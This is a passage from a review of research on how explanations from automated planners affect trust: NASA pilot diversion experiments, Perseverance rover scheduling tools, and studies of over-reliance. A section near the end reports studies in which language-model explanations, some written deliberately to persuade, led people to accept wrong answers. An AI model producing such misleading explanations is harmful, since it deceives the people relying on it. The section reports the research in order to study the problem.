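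The pilots' safety ratings also agreed more closely with the planner's when they used the Logic display. This doesn't show that their judgement improved, because the Value and Logic displays gave them the planner's own assessment, colour-coded on the same scale they used for their ratings, from "excellent" to "unacceptable".

The rankings are more informative because the pilots could consider everything they knew. The table shows the correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's.

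| | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots and planner had the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilots knew something the planner didn't | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Overall, the correlation was 0.67 when both had the same information and 0.26 when the pilots knew more (p < 0.01). The pilots evidently used what they knew about the passenger or the aircraft.

With the Logic display, the pilots' rankings seemed to move closer to the planner's even though the planner lacked an important fact (bottom right-hand figure), which is a possible warning sign. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing. But the differences between displays weren't statistically significant in either row, and each figure comes from about 12 rankings, so the shift could easily be chance.

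### What pilots still wanted to know

A larger NASA study collected pilots' opinions of the planner under more realistic conditions. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015), 35 airline pilots at a ground station supported a colleague who was flying alone. When something went wrong, they used the planner to find a diversion. The display showed each route on a map and gave a short explanation of each option.

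In 73% of cases, the pilots reported that they understood why the planner had ranked its top option first. But they may have worked this out from experience, since any airline pilot knows that weather and runway length matter. In the debriefing, several asked for better explanations. One had "no clue why the recommendations were picked". Another complained that there was no explanation of why the planner hadn't chosen the closest airport. The two-letter codes and short texts didn't answer this contrastive question because they described each option separately.

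Dao and colleagues interpret the pilots' behaviour as a sign of reasonable trust, because most looked at no more than one alternative before going along with the planner. But the script required them to end up with the planner's first choice, so they had little reason to look for a better one. The study can show what pilots wanted explained, but not whether explanations would have changed their choices.

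### Six aircraft and little time

NASA later extended the planner and renamed it the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) used it to repeat the comparison of displays under time pressure. Twelve commercial pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours, played a ground operator who had to find diversions for six aircraft at once. This job doesn't exist yet, but it combines tasks that dispatchers and first officers do today.

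The researchers varied two factors:

- **Transparency:** as in the earlier experiment, the display gave only the recommendation and basic facts (Baseline), added the chance of success (Value), or also added the reasons (Logic). Each pilot used each display in two of six scenarios.
- **Risk:** in every scenario, the best diversion had a good chance of success (80–100%) for three of the aircraft and a much poorer one (40–65%) for the other three.

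The planner always recommended the option it rated safest. The pilots could check the weather reports and approach charts behind a recommendation, or ask the planner about other airports.

Trust again rose with transparency and was highest with the Logic display (p < 0.05). Pilots looked up the weather or charts for 61–65% of recommendations with the Baseline display, but only 28–44% with the other two (p = 0.015). The next table shows how often pilots explored other options and how many accepted all six recommendations for each combination of aircraft type and display.

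| | Baseline | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored other options, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Explored other options, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who accepted everything, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who accepted everything, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

With the Baseline display, the pilots explored as often for low-risk aircraft as for high-risk ones. Once they saw the chance of success, they spent less effort on the low-risk aircraft and kept looking for better options for the high-risk ones. That is a sensible use of limited time, provided the planner's estimates are right.

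Adding the reasons to the number barely changed how much the pilots checked or explored. The number alone seems to have changed their behaviour, though they reported the most trust when they also had the reasons.

### Did trust and agreement move together?

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that pilots' agreement with the planner increased with transparency, but the effect was not significant in their statistical test (p > 0.10). Agreement ranged from 73% to 95%, which left little room for an increase. The pilots agreed significantly less often when the risk was high (p = 0.046), and this difference seemed to appear only when the display showed the risk.

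For high-risk aircraft, the fewest pilots accepted every recommendation with the Logic display, which had the highest trust score. With 12 pilots, a drop from five to two could be chance, so the study doesn't establish that reasons make pilots reject more recommendations. But it also gives no good evidence that agreement rose with trust. The trust questionnaire covered all six aircraft together, so it can't show whether the pilots trusted the planner less when the risk was high.

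Small samples make such questions hard to settle. In a simple comparison of two displays, researchers testing 12 pilots have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is large, about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes between displays. The 2014 and 2016 experiments recruited pilots through the same university foundation. All the pilots in the 2014 experiment had already taken part in NASA studies, so they may have been more open to new technology than other pilots.

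Even a clear rise in agreement wouldn't have shown that the pilots made better decisions, because Sadler and colleagues had no measure of a correct decision apart from the planner's risk estimate. In interviews, the pilots said they also consider whether an airport has services for their airline. A pilot who chose a slightly riskier runway for that reason would count as disagreeing with the planner, although an airline might approve of the choice.

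The 2010 study came closer to an independent test because the crews usually had to fly to the runway they had chosen. Colorado Springs was a bad choice because they crashed there, regardless of how the planner's model rated it. Meuleau and colleagues wrote that if they could start again, they would first have pilots fly many different approaches in damaged aircraft, use the results to improve the model, and only then test whether the planner helped pilots decide. Such flights could also give researchers a way to judge pilots' choices without relying on the planner.

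Simulators can't recreate everything that affects a real diversion. Pilots know that a simulated crash won't kill anyone and that an emergency is coming. In the 2014 experiment, they clicked through slides and, unlike at work, couldn't consult a dispatcher or air traffic control.

### Judging plans that may be wrong

The pilots in the 2016 experiment had no obviously bad plans to reject. Other researchers had pilots evaluate both accurate and inaccurate emergency descent plans under time pressure. Each plan appeared on a map and as a list of actions. Some lists also gave the reasons for critical actions, or showed which actions had to happen in a particular order.

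This additional information improved some aspects of the pilots' reasoning about the plans, but overall they were little better than chance at judging whether a plan was accurate. Knowing why a plan includes an early turn can help a pilot think about it, but the pilot still has to work out whether the damaged aircraft can make the turn and what that means for the rest of the descent.

Asking pilots to produce their own plan for comparison may not help either. *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) describes an emergency planning aid that airline pilots tested in a simulator. A version that only checked plans the pilots entered themselves significantly worsened their performance and increased their workload. Pritchett concluded that such an aid has to suggest a safe route. This is a problem for explanations that depend on the user naming an alternative.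 A dispatcher can ask "why not the other truck?" in a few seconds, but a pilot may have to specify a whole descent while flying a damaged aircraft.

How much information pilots need also depends on their training. In a separate study of warnings about equipment failures, Pritchett found that 12 Army helicopter pilots needed only the name of a failure if they had practised the response, but benefited from more detail if the failure was unfamiliar. The same could apply to plans. A pilot may need only the word "crosswind" to reject a familiar runway, but a fuller explanation when damage has changed how the aircraft flies.

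### Letting the user change the priorities

A better explanation can't correct the planner's ranking when the planner has no information about a sick passenger. A later version therefore let users change which factors mattered most in the ranking. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues), four airline dispatchers and two pilots monitored up to 30 simulated aircraft from a ground station. Unlike the earlier studies, this one included people who do similar work on the ground every day.

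When a user selected "medical emergency", the planner gave more weight to arrival time and the distance to a hospital. A table showed the weights and how each airport scored. In one example, the planner recommended Cheyenne over Denver, which was closer, because Cheyenne's trauma centre was only three nautical miles from the airport. The user could then change the weights and see how the recommendation changed, as in the contrastive method.

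All six participants preferred this version to one without the table, the weights and an electronic checklist. They were also more confident that they had chosen appropriate diversions, with an average rating of 7.8 out of 9 compared with 6.3 (p = 0.01). But their willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation barely changed (5.7 compared with 5.2, p = 0.41). One participant said the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

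These results can't show which feature helped, because the researchers added all of them at once. Both versions also included a window with the reasons for a recommendation, so the study didn't test the effect of giving reasons. Brandt and colleagues describe their work as an initial study to demonstrate the features and gather feedback.

### Support before the emergency

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) question whether a recommendation is the best place to start. In *Beyond Recommendations*, they point out that pilots prepare for diversions throughout a flight by keeping track of the airports around them. They developed a system that gives small hints during normal flight, such as a limitation at a nearby airport, but doesn't recommend where to go. In a study with 32 professional pilots, they compared this system with one that gives recommendations, one that does both, and one without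 AI.

The hints helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system. Hints combined with recommendations also led to faster decisions. The pilots' comments suggested they mainly wanted help gathering information quickly. This fits Smith's argument for bringing in a planner early, although his rover scientists had a whole night to plan.

*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, another recent paper, uses professional pilots' answers to an online survey to train software that chooses airports using readable "if–then" rules. The most accurate rule-based version matched the expected choice in about 86% of cases, compared with 82% for a neural network whose reasoning is harder to inspect. The paper reports no test of whether pilots understand the rules or decide better with them.

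Neither of these papers compares the same recommendation with and without reasons, so the 2014 and 2016 experiments still provide more direct evidence about explanations, despite their age and small size. Training software on pilots' preferences also creates a problem that readable rules can't solve. Several crews in the 2010 study preferred the long runway at Colorado Springs, and software that had learned this preference could give "choose the longest runway" as its reason, which many pilots might find convincing.

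## How were explanations used in planning for the Perseverance rover?

The Perseverance rover's operators have used an automated planner in their daily work since the rover landed on Mars in February 2021, whereas NASA's pilots used theirs in simulators and experiments. The operators' planner on the ground is called Copilot, and a tool called Crosscheck shows them why Copilot has left an activity out of a schedule. Since October 2023, a second planner on board the rover has also been changing the schedule during the day.

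### Many specialists, one plan

As on the earlier rovers, scientists and engineers from many fields have to agree on a single plan. This plan often covers one *sol* (a Martian day) and has to fit the longer-term plans.

*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (Chan, Argueta and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with ten operators who had worked on Perseverance, its predecessor Curiosity, or both. Much of what they described was explaining things to each other. They told engineers what the scientists were trying to achieve, and told scientists what each option would require. The missions created special roles for this explaining work months after operations began, when the need became clear.

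Chan, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Skills for Hard Missions*, then observed the Perseverance team for five sols. They followed people in key coordinating roles and recorded conversations involving about 45 people. They sorted 585 observations by what the speaker was doing:

| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Reaching a decision in time, for example by pointing out a constraint | 39% |
| Helping scientists and engineers understand each other | 23% |
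| Responding to morale, opinions and disagreement | 20% |
| Filling gaps in knowledge, including how a tool or algorithm works | 19% |

The researchers followed the coordinators, so these shares don't describe the whole team. Still, the study shows that a rover planner may have to pass an explanation on to the geologist whose measurement is missing and the engineer who knows whether a limit can change. Laboratory tasks miss this need because a lay participant only has to understand the explanation herself.

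The interviews also support Smith's view that rover scientists work out what they want while they plan. Chan and colleagues therefore object to planning software that expects a complete statement of intent at the start. However, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, who helped to introduce the planner on the rover, write in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (2025) that users "already know what they want" and only have to be persuaded to say it. Both views could be right about different decisions. For example, a scientist may know from the start that a photograph needs morning light, but not whether taking it is worth a shorter drive.

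### How Copilot builds a schedule

On most earlier rover missions, science planners built the schedule by hand. For Perseverance, they enter activities and constraints into a program called COCPIT, and an automated planner called Copilot computes the schedule. For example, an activity may have to start within a certain time range, use the rover's arm, or follow another activity. Copilot also adds periods of heating and sleep that no scientist requested, because motors and instruments must be heated before use and the battery charges only while the rover sleeps.

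*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Copilot works. It takes activities in order of priority and looks for a time for each one that satisfies its constraints and fits around the activities already scheduled. The scheduler is *non-backtracking*, meaning that it never moves or removes an activity it placed earlier in the same run. If it can't find a time for an activity, it leaves that activity out and goes on to the next.

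The rover can't run a longer search that reconsiders earlier choices, because the share of its processor available for planning is several thousand times slower than a typical laptop. A computer on Earth could, but the team wanted Copilot to prepare operators for the planner on the rover, so both use the same basic algorithm.

Suppose a drill test and a close-up photograph each take an hour and need the rover's arm. The drill test can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, but the photograph has to start at 10:00. If the drill test has higher priority, Copilot may schedule it at 10:00 and then be unable to schedule the photograph. Both would fit if the drill test started at 11:00.

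A science planner who checks the photograph's own constraints will find nothing wrong. If Copilot had scheduled the photograph at an unsuitable time, she could probably have seen which constraint was missing from the model. She has much less information to work from when an activity is left out of the schedule.

The obstacle comes from where Copilot placed the earlier activity, so the failure also doesn't prove that the two activities conflict. The minimal correction sets discussed earlier, by contrast, resolve conflicts that exist in every possible plan. Copilot's software can adjust priorities to produce better schedules, but an activity may still fail because of an earlier placement.

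### From a missing activity to a remedy

Agrawal and colleagues give Crosscheck three functions: displaying the schedule, explaining failures and guiding users towards constraints they could relax.

The display has separate timelines for the activities already placed, those still waiting and those that failed, as well as for energy and peak power. Users can go back to the moment when Copilot tried to place a particular activity, or click on the energy timeline to see what has used the most energy so far. In one sample list, the four activities that used the most energy are all heating activities. These lists can mislead, however, because they include energy used before the battery was last full, which can't have caused a later shortage.

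To explain why an activity could not be scheduled, Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity would have failed. If the activity was 40th in line, Crosscheck tries to schedule it after only about half of the activities ahead of it. If it fits, the obstacle is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Crosscheck repeats this on the remaining half and finds the point in about six runs.

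The shortcut works because Copilot never moves activities it has already scheduled, so scheduling more activities first usually just leaves less room for the rest. One exception is an activity that another one requires, such as stowing the drill. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until it has included every higher-priority activity that could meet it.

Crosscheck then compares the times that each constraint allows. It checks the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds a set with no time in common. In realistic plans, these sets have contained at most three constraints. If the constraints leave a suitable time, the obstacle must be energy, peak power, sleep or heating, and Crosscheck reports which of these ruled out the times Copilot tried.

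Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover*, follow one failed activity to a remedy:

1. COCPIT shows that Copilot has left the activity out, and the science planner opens Crosscheck.
2. Crosscheck reports that the activity's allowed start times don't overlap with the times when the rover's radio communication permits it. The activity would already have failed at the second step, just after Copilot placed a communication session.
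3. The planner could move the session, change which sessions the activity can overlap with, or change the activity's start times.
4. Science planners can't change the first two, so she changes the start times and runs Copilot again.

The second run may reveal another obstacle, because Crosscheck analyses the earliest failure and later activities may also be in the way.

The human planner has to supply the knowledge in step 4. Agrawal and colleagues describe guidance on relaxing constraints as one of Crosscheck's functions, but they list explicit suggestions as future work. The version they describe identifies the constraints involved, and the human planner decides which to change and by how much.

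That decision can be difficult even for the people who built the tool. In another example, one activity depends on a second, and this dependency conflicts with the first activity's allowed times and the equipment it needs. Agrawal and colleagues think a science planner is unlikely to be able to remove the dependency, so they suggest rescheduling the second activity. Yelamanchili and colleagues, a larger team that includes all three of them, expect the planner to change or remove the dependency. To recommend a remedy, software would need information about which constraints a planner has the authority to change.

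Science planners tested Crosscheck every week during its development. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the planners could usually see what to change from Crosscheck's short failure notes alone, but the paper gives no success rate. People without a background in scheduling were unfamiliar with terms such as "valid intervals". To understand everything on the screen, they also had to know that Copilot places activities in priority order.

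The photograph is missing from the plan because of the order in which Copilot searched, so a complete explanation has to include that order. Fox and colleagues hoped that experts could understand a plan from the model without following the search, but this case is an exception.

Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) report in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that Copilot and Crosscheck were both part of daily operations by March 2021. At that point, Copilot mainly scheduled sleep and heating. The team later gave it more freedom over the timing of other activities.

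### When the rover changes the plan

Operators used to send Mars rovers a fixed start time for every activity and allow plenty of time for each. On Curiosity, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted, so the rover often sat idle. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes the Onboard Planner, the software that replaced these fixed times on Perseverance. The planner has been in primary operation since 5 October 2023.

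*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difference. Under the old system, the rover would start a set of observations at 11:54:30 and a drive at 13:12:34. Under the new one, the observations have a window from 11:30 to 13:30, and the drive has to start after them. If the observations finish early, the rover can start the drive earlier or go to sleep sooner, and if they take too long, it can delay the drive.

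Larger deviations make the Onboard Planner compute a new schedule. Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that it does this about 16 times per sol, with a range of 5 to 55.

Operators can't approve each new schedule, because they learn about it only after the rover has sent back its data. They have to accept a range of possible outcomes in advance and find out afterwards which one occurred. This makes the questions about replanning on Fox and colleagues' list very important, although nobody asked them in the studies of finished plans.

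The team first considered simulating every way the rover's day could go and preventing the bad outcomes, but according to Hazelrig and colleagues, it settled for simulating the most likely course of the day and reacting to problems as they arise. Constraints rule out many possibilities. For example, the rover uses most of its cameras only in daylight, and it can't use the instruments on its mast while placing those on its arm. Other software on the rover protects it from faults. Operators therefore approve a plan partly because they trust these constraints and protections, without having seen every schedule the plan could produce.

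### How the team tried to earn trust

Connell and colleagues write that agreeing on the new process and earning trust were often harder than developing the software. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a deliberately gradual introduction.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | The team tests the planner on a nearly identical rover on Earth. |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controls Perseverance for about 30 minutes with dummy activities, and later for a whole sol with real ones. |
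| July 2023 | More than 150 staff attend training, which consists of seven sessions and over ten hours of material. |
| August 2023 | Operators rehearse the full process with the rover on Earth. |
| October 2023 | Regular use begins. The planner can shift activities in time but has to keep their order. |
| By May 2024 | The last of the capabilities the team wanted are available. The planner can now reorder activities and add optional ones. |

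Software testing had started in 2021. Parjan and Gaines report that it revealed 57 anomalies and that the team resolved them all. Reich and Chien later counted 59 problem reports from 182 test cases. Because the rover had been working on Mars for hundreds of sols, testers could use real plans and see what the Onboard Planner would have done with them.

Operators plan each day using a simulation based on the rover's software. It predicts a schedule they can review, although it has to rely on forecasts of temperature and battery charge. Afterwards, a dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, and another tool creates a copy of the plan with the actual activity times.

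The rover can't send back a full record of its decisions without using up transmission capacity needed for other data. Engineers can instead rerun the planner on Earth from the conditions it started with on Mars and follow each step.

The team also limited what the planner could do. At first, the ground software added constraints to every plan to preserve the order of activities and restrict how far they could shift. The team left several of the planner's features switched off because their benefit didn't justify the work of testing and supporting them. Scientists can still set an exact time for an activity, and the team assured them that they would still control when their activities could happen.

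For about the first six months, an expert on the Onboard Planner joined the daily work as operators prepared plans and examined the results. The expert explained the planner's behaviour and checked its new data files. The role resembles those that Chan and colleagues found on these missions, in which people had to explain one group's work to another.

The team also had criteria for returning to the old system. One was a run of unusually long planning shifts. Operators would also probably switch back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly".

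Some of the training was meant to lower operators' expectations. Hazelrig and colleagues warn that experienced operators might expect the rover to save energy by choosing a warmer time of day, and could be surprised by how "dumb" it is. Nine times out of ten, the rover starts an activity as early as its constraints allow, even if this wastes energy. The team taught operators to expect this and built a ground tool to choose more efficient time windows. Knowing a rule like this could help an operator predict many schedules, while a separate explanation of each schedule might not.

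Other behaviour remained hard to understand. To handle heating, the planner needs several workarounds that operators can't see, so the rover sometimes seems to them to break the laws of physics. The mission also used three models of the rover's power that weren't fully consistent, so an explanation based on one of them could be wrong about what happens on Mars.

### Use, productivity and faults

The next table shows how much the team has used the Onboard Planner. The January figures come from Waldram, the September figures from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), and the December figures from a conference abstract with the same title (Chien, 2026).

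| | January 2025 | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | over 400 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 | over 700 |
| Activities carried out | 7,810 | 11,864 | over 12,000 |
| Kilometres driven | 13 | 17.4 | over 20 |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 | over 10 |

The mission has gone back to fixed sequences only in special circumstances, such as software updates and the period when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

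There are also signs of higher productivity. Parjan and Gaines report an early drive that went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a sol for other work. At first, about 20% of the energy saved went to waste because the battery was full. Optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy to spare, let operators use more of these savings. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. The high success rate suggests that forecasts made on the ground were still cautious.

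The mission aimed to finish planning in five hours, but Waldram gives an average of 6.5. Hazelrig and colleagues report less than six hours for single-sol plans, and say that planning has become about an hour faster since the Onboard Planner was introduced.

From October 2023 to March 2025, the mission recorded 159 anomalies, of which 25 involved the new system. Waldram counted anything that differed from the old way of working, including mistakes in ground procedures. Six related to failed activities, and most of the causes he lists for these concern heating. The team found far more of the problems on the ground than on Mars, and none forced it to stop using the planner.

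These figures don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Unlike the pilot experiments, the mission never compared operators with and without explanations. Crosscheck was in use almost from the start, so there is no earlier period without it to compare against. When the Onboard Planner arrived, operators also received new training, simulations and displays, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. The planner would also reduce the rover's idle hours even if nobody understood it.

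Staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, built these tools, wrote the reports on them, and co-wrote both studies of the operators. They know the work better than almost any outside researcher could, but they have an interest in showing that their system succeeded.

Their main evidence for trust is that operators kept using the planner and that few faults occurred. Reich and Chien, for example, say that the small number of anomalies validates the operators' trust. But the small number of anomalies is better evidence that the planner was reliable than that operators could tell when to doubt it. Hazelrig and colleagues suggest another reason operators kept using the planner. Experienced operators can feel helpless when it fails in an unfamiliar way, but they tolerate this because the benefits are so large.

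## Do explanations help experts reject a bad plan?

Designers can't foresee every situation in which people will use a planner, so they usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this the typical "safety valve". An explanation ought to help that person find the bad plans, but it can also make them more willing to accept any plan. The risk is greatest when the planning model is wrong, as with the heavy truck and the bridge, because the explanation can still sound as convincing as one for a good plan.

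### A true reason for a dangerous route

In an experiment with 30 airline pilots, the planning software made a mistake of this kind. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, asked the pilots to reroute flights around bad weather in four cases. Ten pilots used each version of the software:

- **Drawing:** the pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
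- **Request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Suggestion:** the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case began.

Smith and colleagues chose one case because the computer's suggestion was poor. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged.

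The pilots who received the suggestion also learned that the computer had looked for a route without turbulence or rain. This explanation was accurate, because the forecast showed neither on that route, but it left out the possibility that the forecast was wrong. Four of these ten pilots chose the route, compared with three of those who could request routes and one of those who could only draw them.

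With ten pilots per version, this difference could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't vary the reason, so we can't tell how much it contributed. But the pilots didn't simply accept the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten who received it examined clearly different routes, more than with either of the other versions. Several found a better route to the west, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on the last third, and went back to the suggestion without considering how uncertain the weather was there. Smith and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for what happened.

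### A planner that is sometimes wrong

*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) tested more directly whether explanations help people reject a planner's bad suggestions. The 105 participants, recruited online, played a game in which a chef has to deliver several meals on time. A planner suggested each next step. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw one of two kinds of explanation.

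| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | Chop the tomato. |
| Everything the step makes possible | Chop the tomato for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. |
| The *subgoal*, meaning the meal this step is for | Chop the tomato for the salad. |

About 15% of the suggestions given to three groups of 15 were bad. The software created these by replacing the right step with one for a meal due later, so the mistakes were plausible. Three other groups received only good suggestions, and a seventh had no help. The researchers told participants that some suggestions might be poor and asked them to look out for these.

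All three groups with the unreliable planner followed the good suggestions about equally often, but the participants who saw subgoals avoided more of the bad ones. Their advantage over each of the other two groups was statistically significant in only one of the two games (p < 0.05). The explanation therefore seems to have made people more selective, not just more suspicious or more trusting.

The shorter explanation probably worked because participants could check it. If it named the veggie burger when the salad was due first, they could compare that with the delivery times on the screen. The longer explanation, which follows the method of Seegebarth and colleagues, listed every meal that needed a chopped tomato. The list was accurate, but participants couldn't tell from it which meal the planner was working on.

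The result is also limited because every bad suggestion served the wrong meal and the subgoal named the meal, so the explanation happened to reveal exactly the kind of mistake the researchers had introduced. It would not reveal a fact missing from the model. If the cooker had broken and the planner didn't know, "Move the salmon to the cooking station for the teriyaki salmon" would name the right meal and still be useless advice. Similarly, delivering the meat is a good subgoal for the heavy truck crossing the bridge, but naming it would not reveal a fact about the bridge that the model lacks.

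In a final game without suggestions, people who had seen subgoals delivered meals with significantly less delay than people who had received unexplained suggestions from the unreliable planner. This was true even of people who had seen subgoals with some bad suggestions. The explanations had apparently taught them how the work fits together. Das and colleagues call for tests with experts, who may have less to learn from such explanations. Reasons did little, for example, to help pilots spot inaccurate emergency descent plans.

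### When more information confuses

An expert most needs an explanation when a plan looks wrong, because she must find out whether she or the planner has missed something. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) found that extra information can fail to help in this situation. This Delft University of Technology dissertation is about software that plans drone routes, including near airports, where a drone could collide with a passenger aircraft.

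Zou compared six levels of transparency about how software finds a route. People generally understood the software better at higher levels. But when it did something unexpected and the extra information didn't clearly explain why, they could end up more confused than without that information. Confusion may lead someone to reject a bad plan, but it would also lead them to reject a good plan that surprised them. The study measured understanding, so it doesn't show which happens more often.

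Zou also surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts. When the routing works normally, they find it more useful to know what the drones are doing and where they are going than how the algorithm works. Understanding the algorithm becomes more useful to them when the routing fails.

A later experiment put operators under time pressure. They found it most useful to know how close a drone and a crewed aircraft would come to each other, which lets an operator judge a route without understanding how the software found it. When the routing failed, operators usually looked for more information, such as which constraints had changed. Some of the algorithms build a tree of possible routes by trying random points and connecting them. Zou suggests that a picture of this tree could show an operator where the airspace is probably free, and help her replace a failed route as well as reject it. But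 time pressure and workload can leave operators little opportunity to use such information.

### False trust in language models

Two studies from 2026 examined whether explanations lead people to trust wrong answers from language models. Neither used planning tasks, so their results apply to planners only by analogy. A language model can also write a fluent reason unrelated to how it reached its answer, whereas the methods described earlier compute explanations from the planning model.

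In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry to five groups of 25 high school graduates. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment.

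| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

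Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided reasons and reasoning texts persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Their figures support this only in part. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points and of right answers by about 14. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

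The last column shows what the paper calls *false trust*. Participants who received no explanation did worst on this measure. Palod and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, which gave them little basis for judging an answer without an explanation.

Giving reasons both for and against an answer led to the best result when the answer was wrong, 11 points lower than giving one-sided reasons. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even this difference could be due to chance.

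Participants rated the one-sided reasons as helpful in 83% of cases and the two-sided ones in 72%. They accepted wrong answers most often with the one-sided reasons, the explanations they rated most helpful.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tests explanations meant to mislead. The researchers imagined an attacker who can't change an AI system's answer but can change how the system explains it. They had a language model write persuasive explanations for wrong answers and showed them to more than 200 participants. People trusted these answers nearly as much as right answers with ordinary explanations. The most effective explanations resembled the way experts communicate, with authoritative evidence, a neutral tone and reasoning typical of the field. People were more vulnerable on hard tasks and in fields that depend on facts, such as medicine.

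An explanation computed from a faulty model can easily have the features of a persuasive one, even if nobody meant it to persuade, since it is likely to contain exact figures, a neutral tone and the vocabulary of the job. Fan and colleagues found that most participants based their trust on the explanation itself, not on the facts or the AI system. A domain expert knows more facts to check the explanation against, but they help only if she stops to do so.

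### When professionals override software at work

Overrides are harder to judge at work than in experiments, where researchers decide in advance which suggestions are bad. A worker may override an instruction to correct it, by mistake, or because it is hard to follow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers at Alibaba in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. An algorithm told the workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. They departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

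Sun and colleagues give two reasons why workers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated instruction exactly. For example, an algorithm designed to fill every box may choose one that is just big enough in theory but takes a long time to pack.

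The researchers tried to solve this by changing the algorithm rather than by adding explanations. The new algorithm predicted when a worker was likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted the instruction beforehand. The researchers then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

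An explanation would probably have achieved less. A worker may understand why the smaller box saves space and still find it awkward to pack. Software that treats every override as a misunderstanding would explain the plan again when it should change it.

Shop managers also override recommendations. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment with a system that recommends when to reorder stock and how much. Managers constantly put off orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the managers were right, since a manager may know about a local event or may just be uneasy about a half-empty shelf.

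*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* gives a clearer account of when overrides help, although it concerns sales forecasts rather than plans. Managers at a large retailer improved on the forecasts when there was little historical data or the situation was very uncertain. They could make the results worse when they were under pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives. An explanation could show a manager that a forecast rests on little data, but it can't change her incentives, such as a bonus that rewards ordering too much.

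These field studies show that professionals can help or hurt outcomes when they override recommendations. The studies did not examine how professionals respond to explanations of those recommendations, so they don't show whether explanations would have led to more helpful overrides.

### Three remedies and their cost in time

Researchers have suggested several ways to help people doubt a recommendation when they should. The table applies three of them to the heavy truck example, again with a model that lacks the bridge's weight limit.

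| Remedy | What the driver might learn |
|---|---|
| Reasons for and against the plan | For: the meat arrives fresh. Against: it arrives with only one minute to spare. |
| Stated limits of the model | The plan assumes that every truck can use every road. |
| Evidence on the driver's own idea | If he avoids the bridge and drives past the grocer's, the meat spoils four minutes before he arrives. |

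#### Reasons for and against

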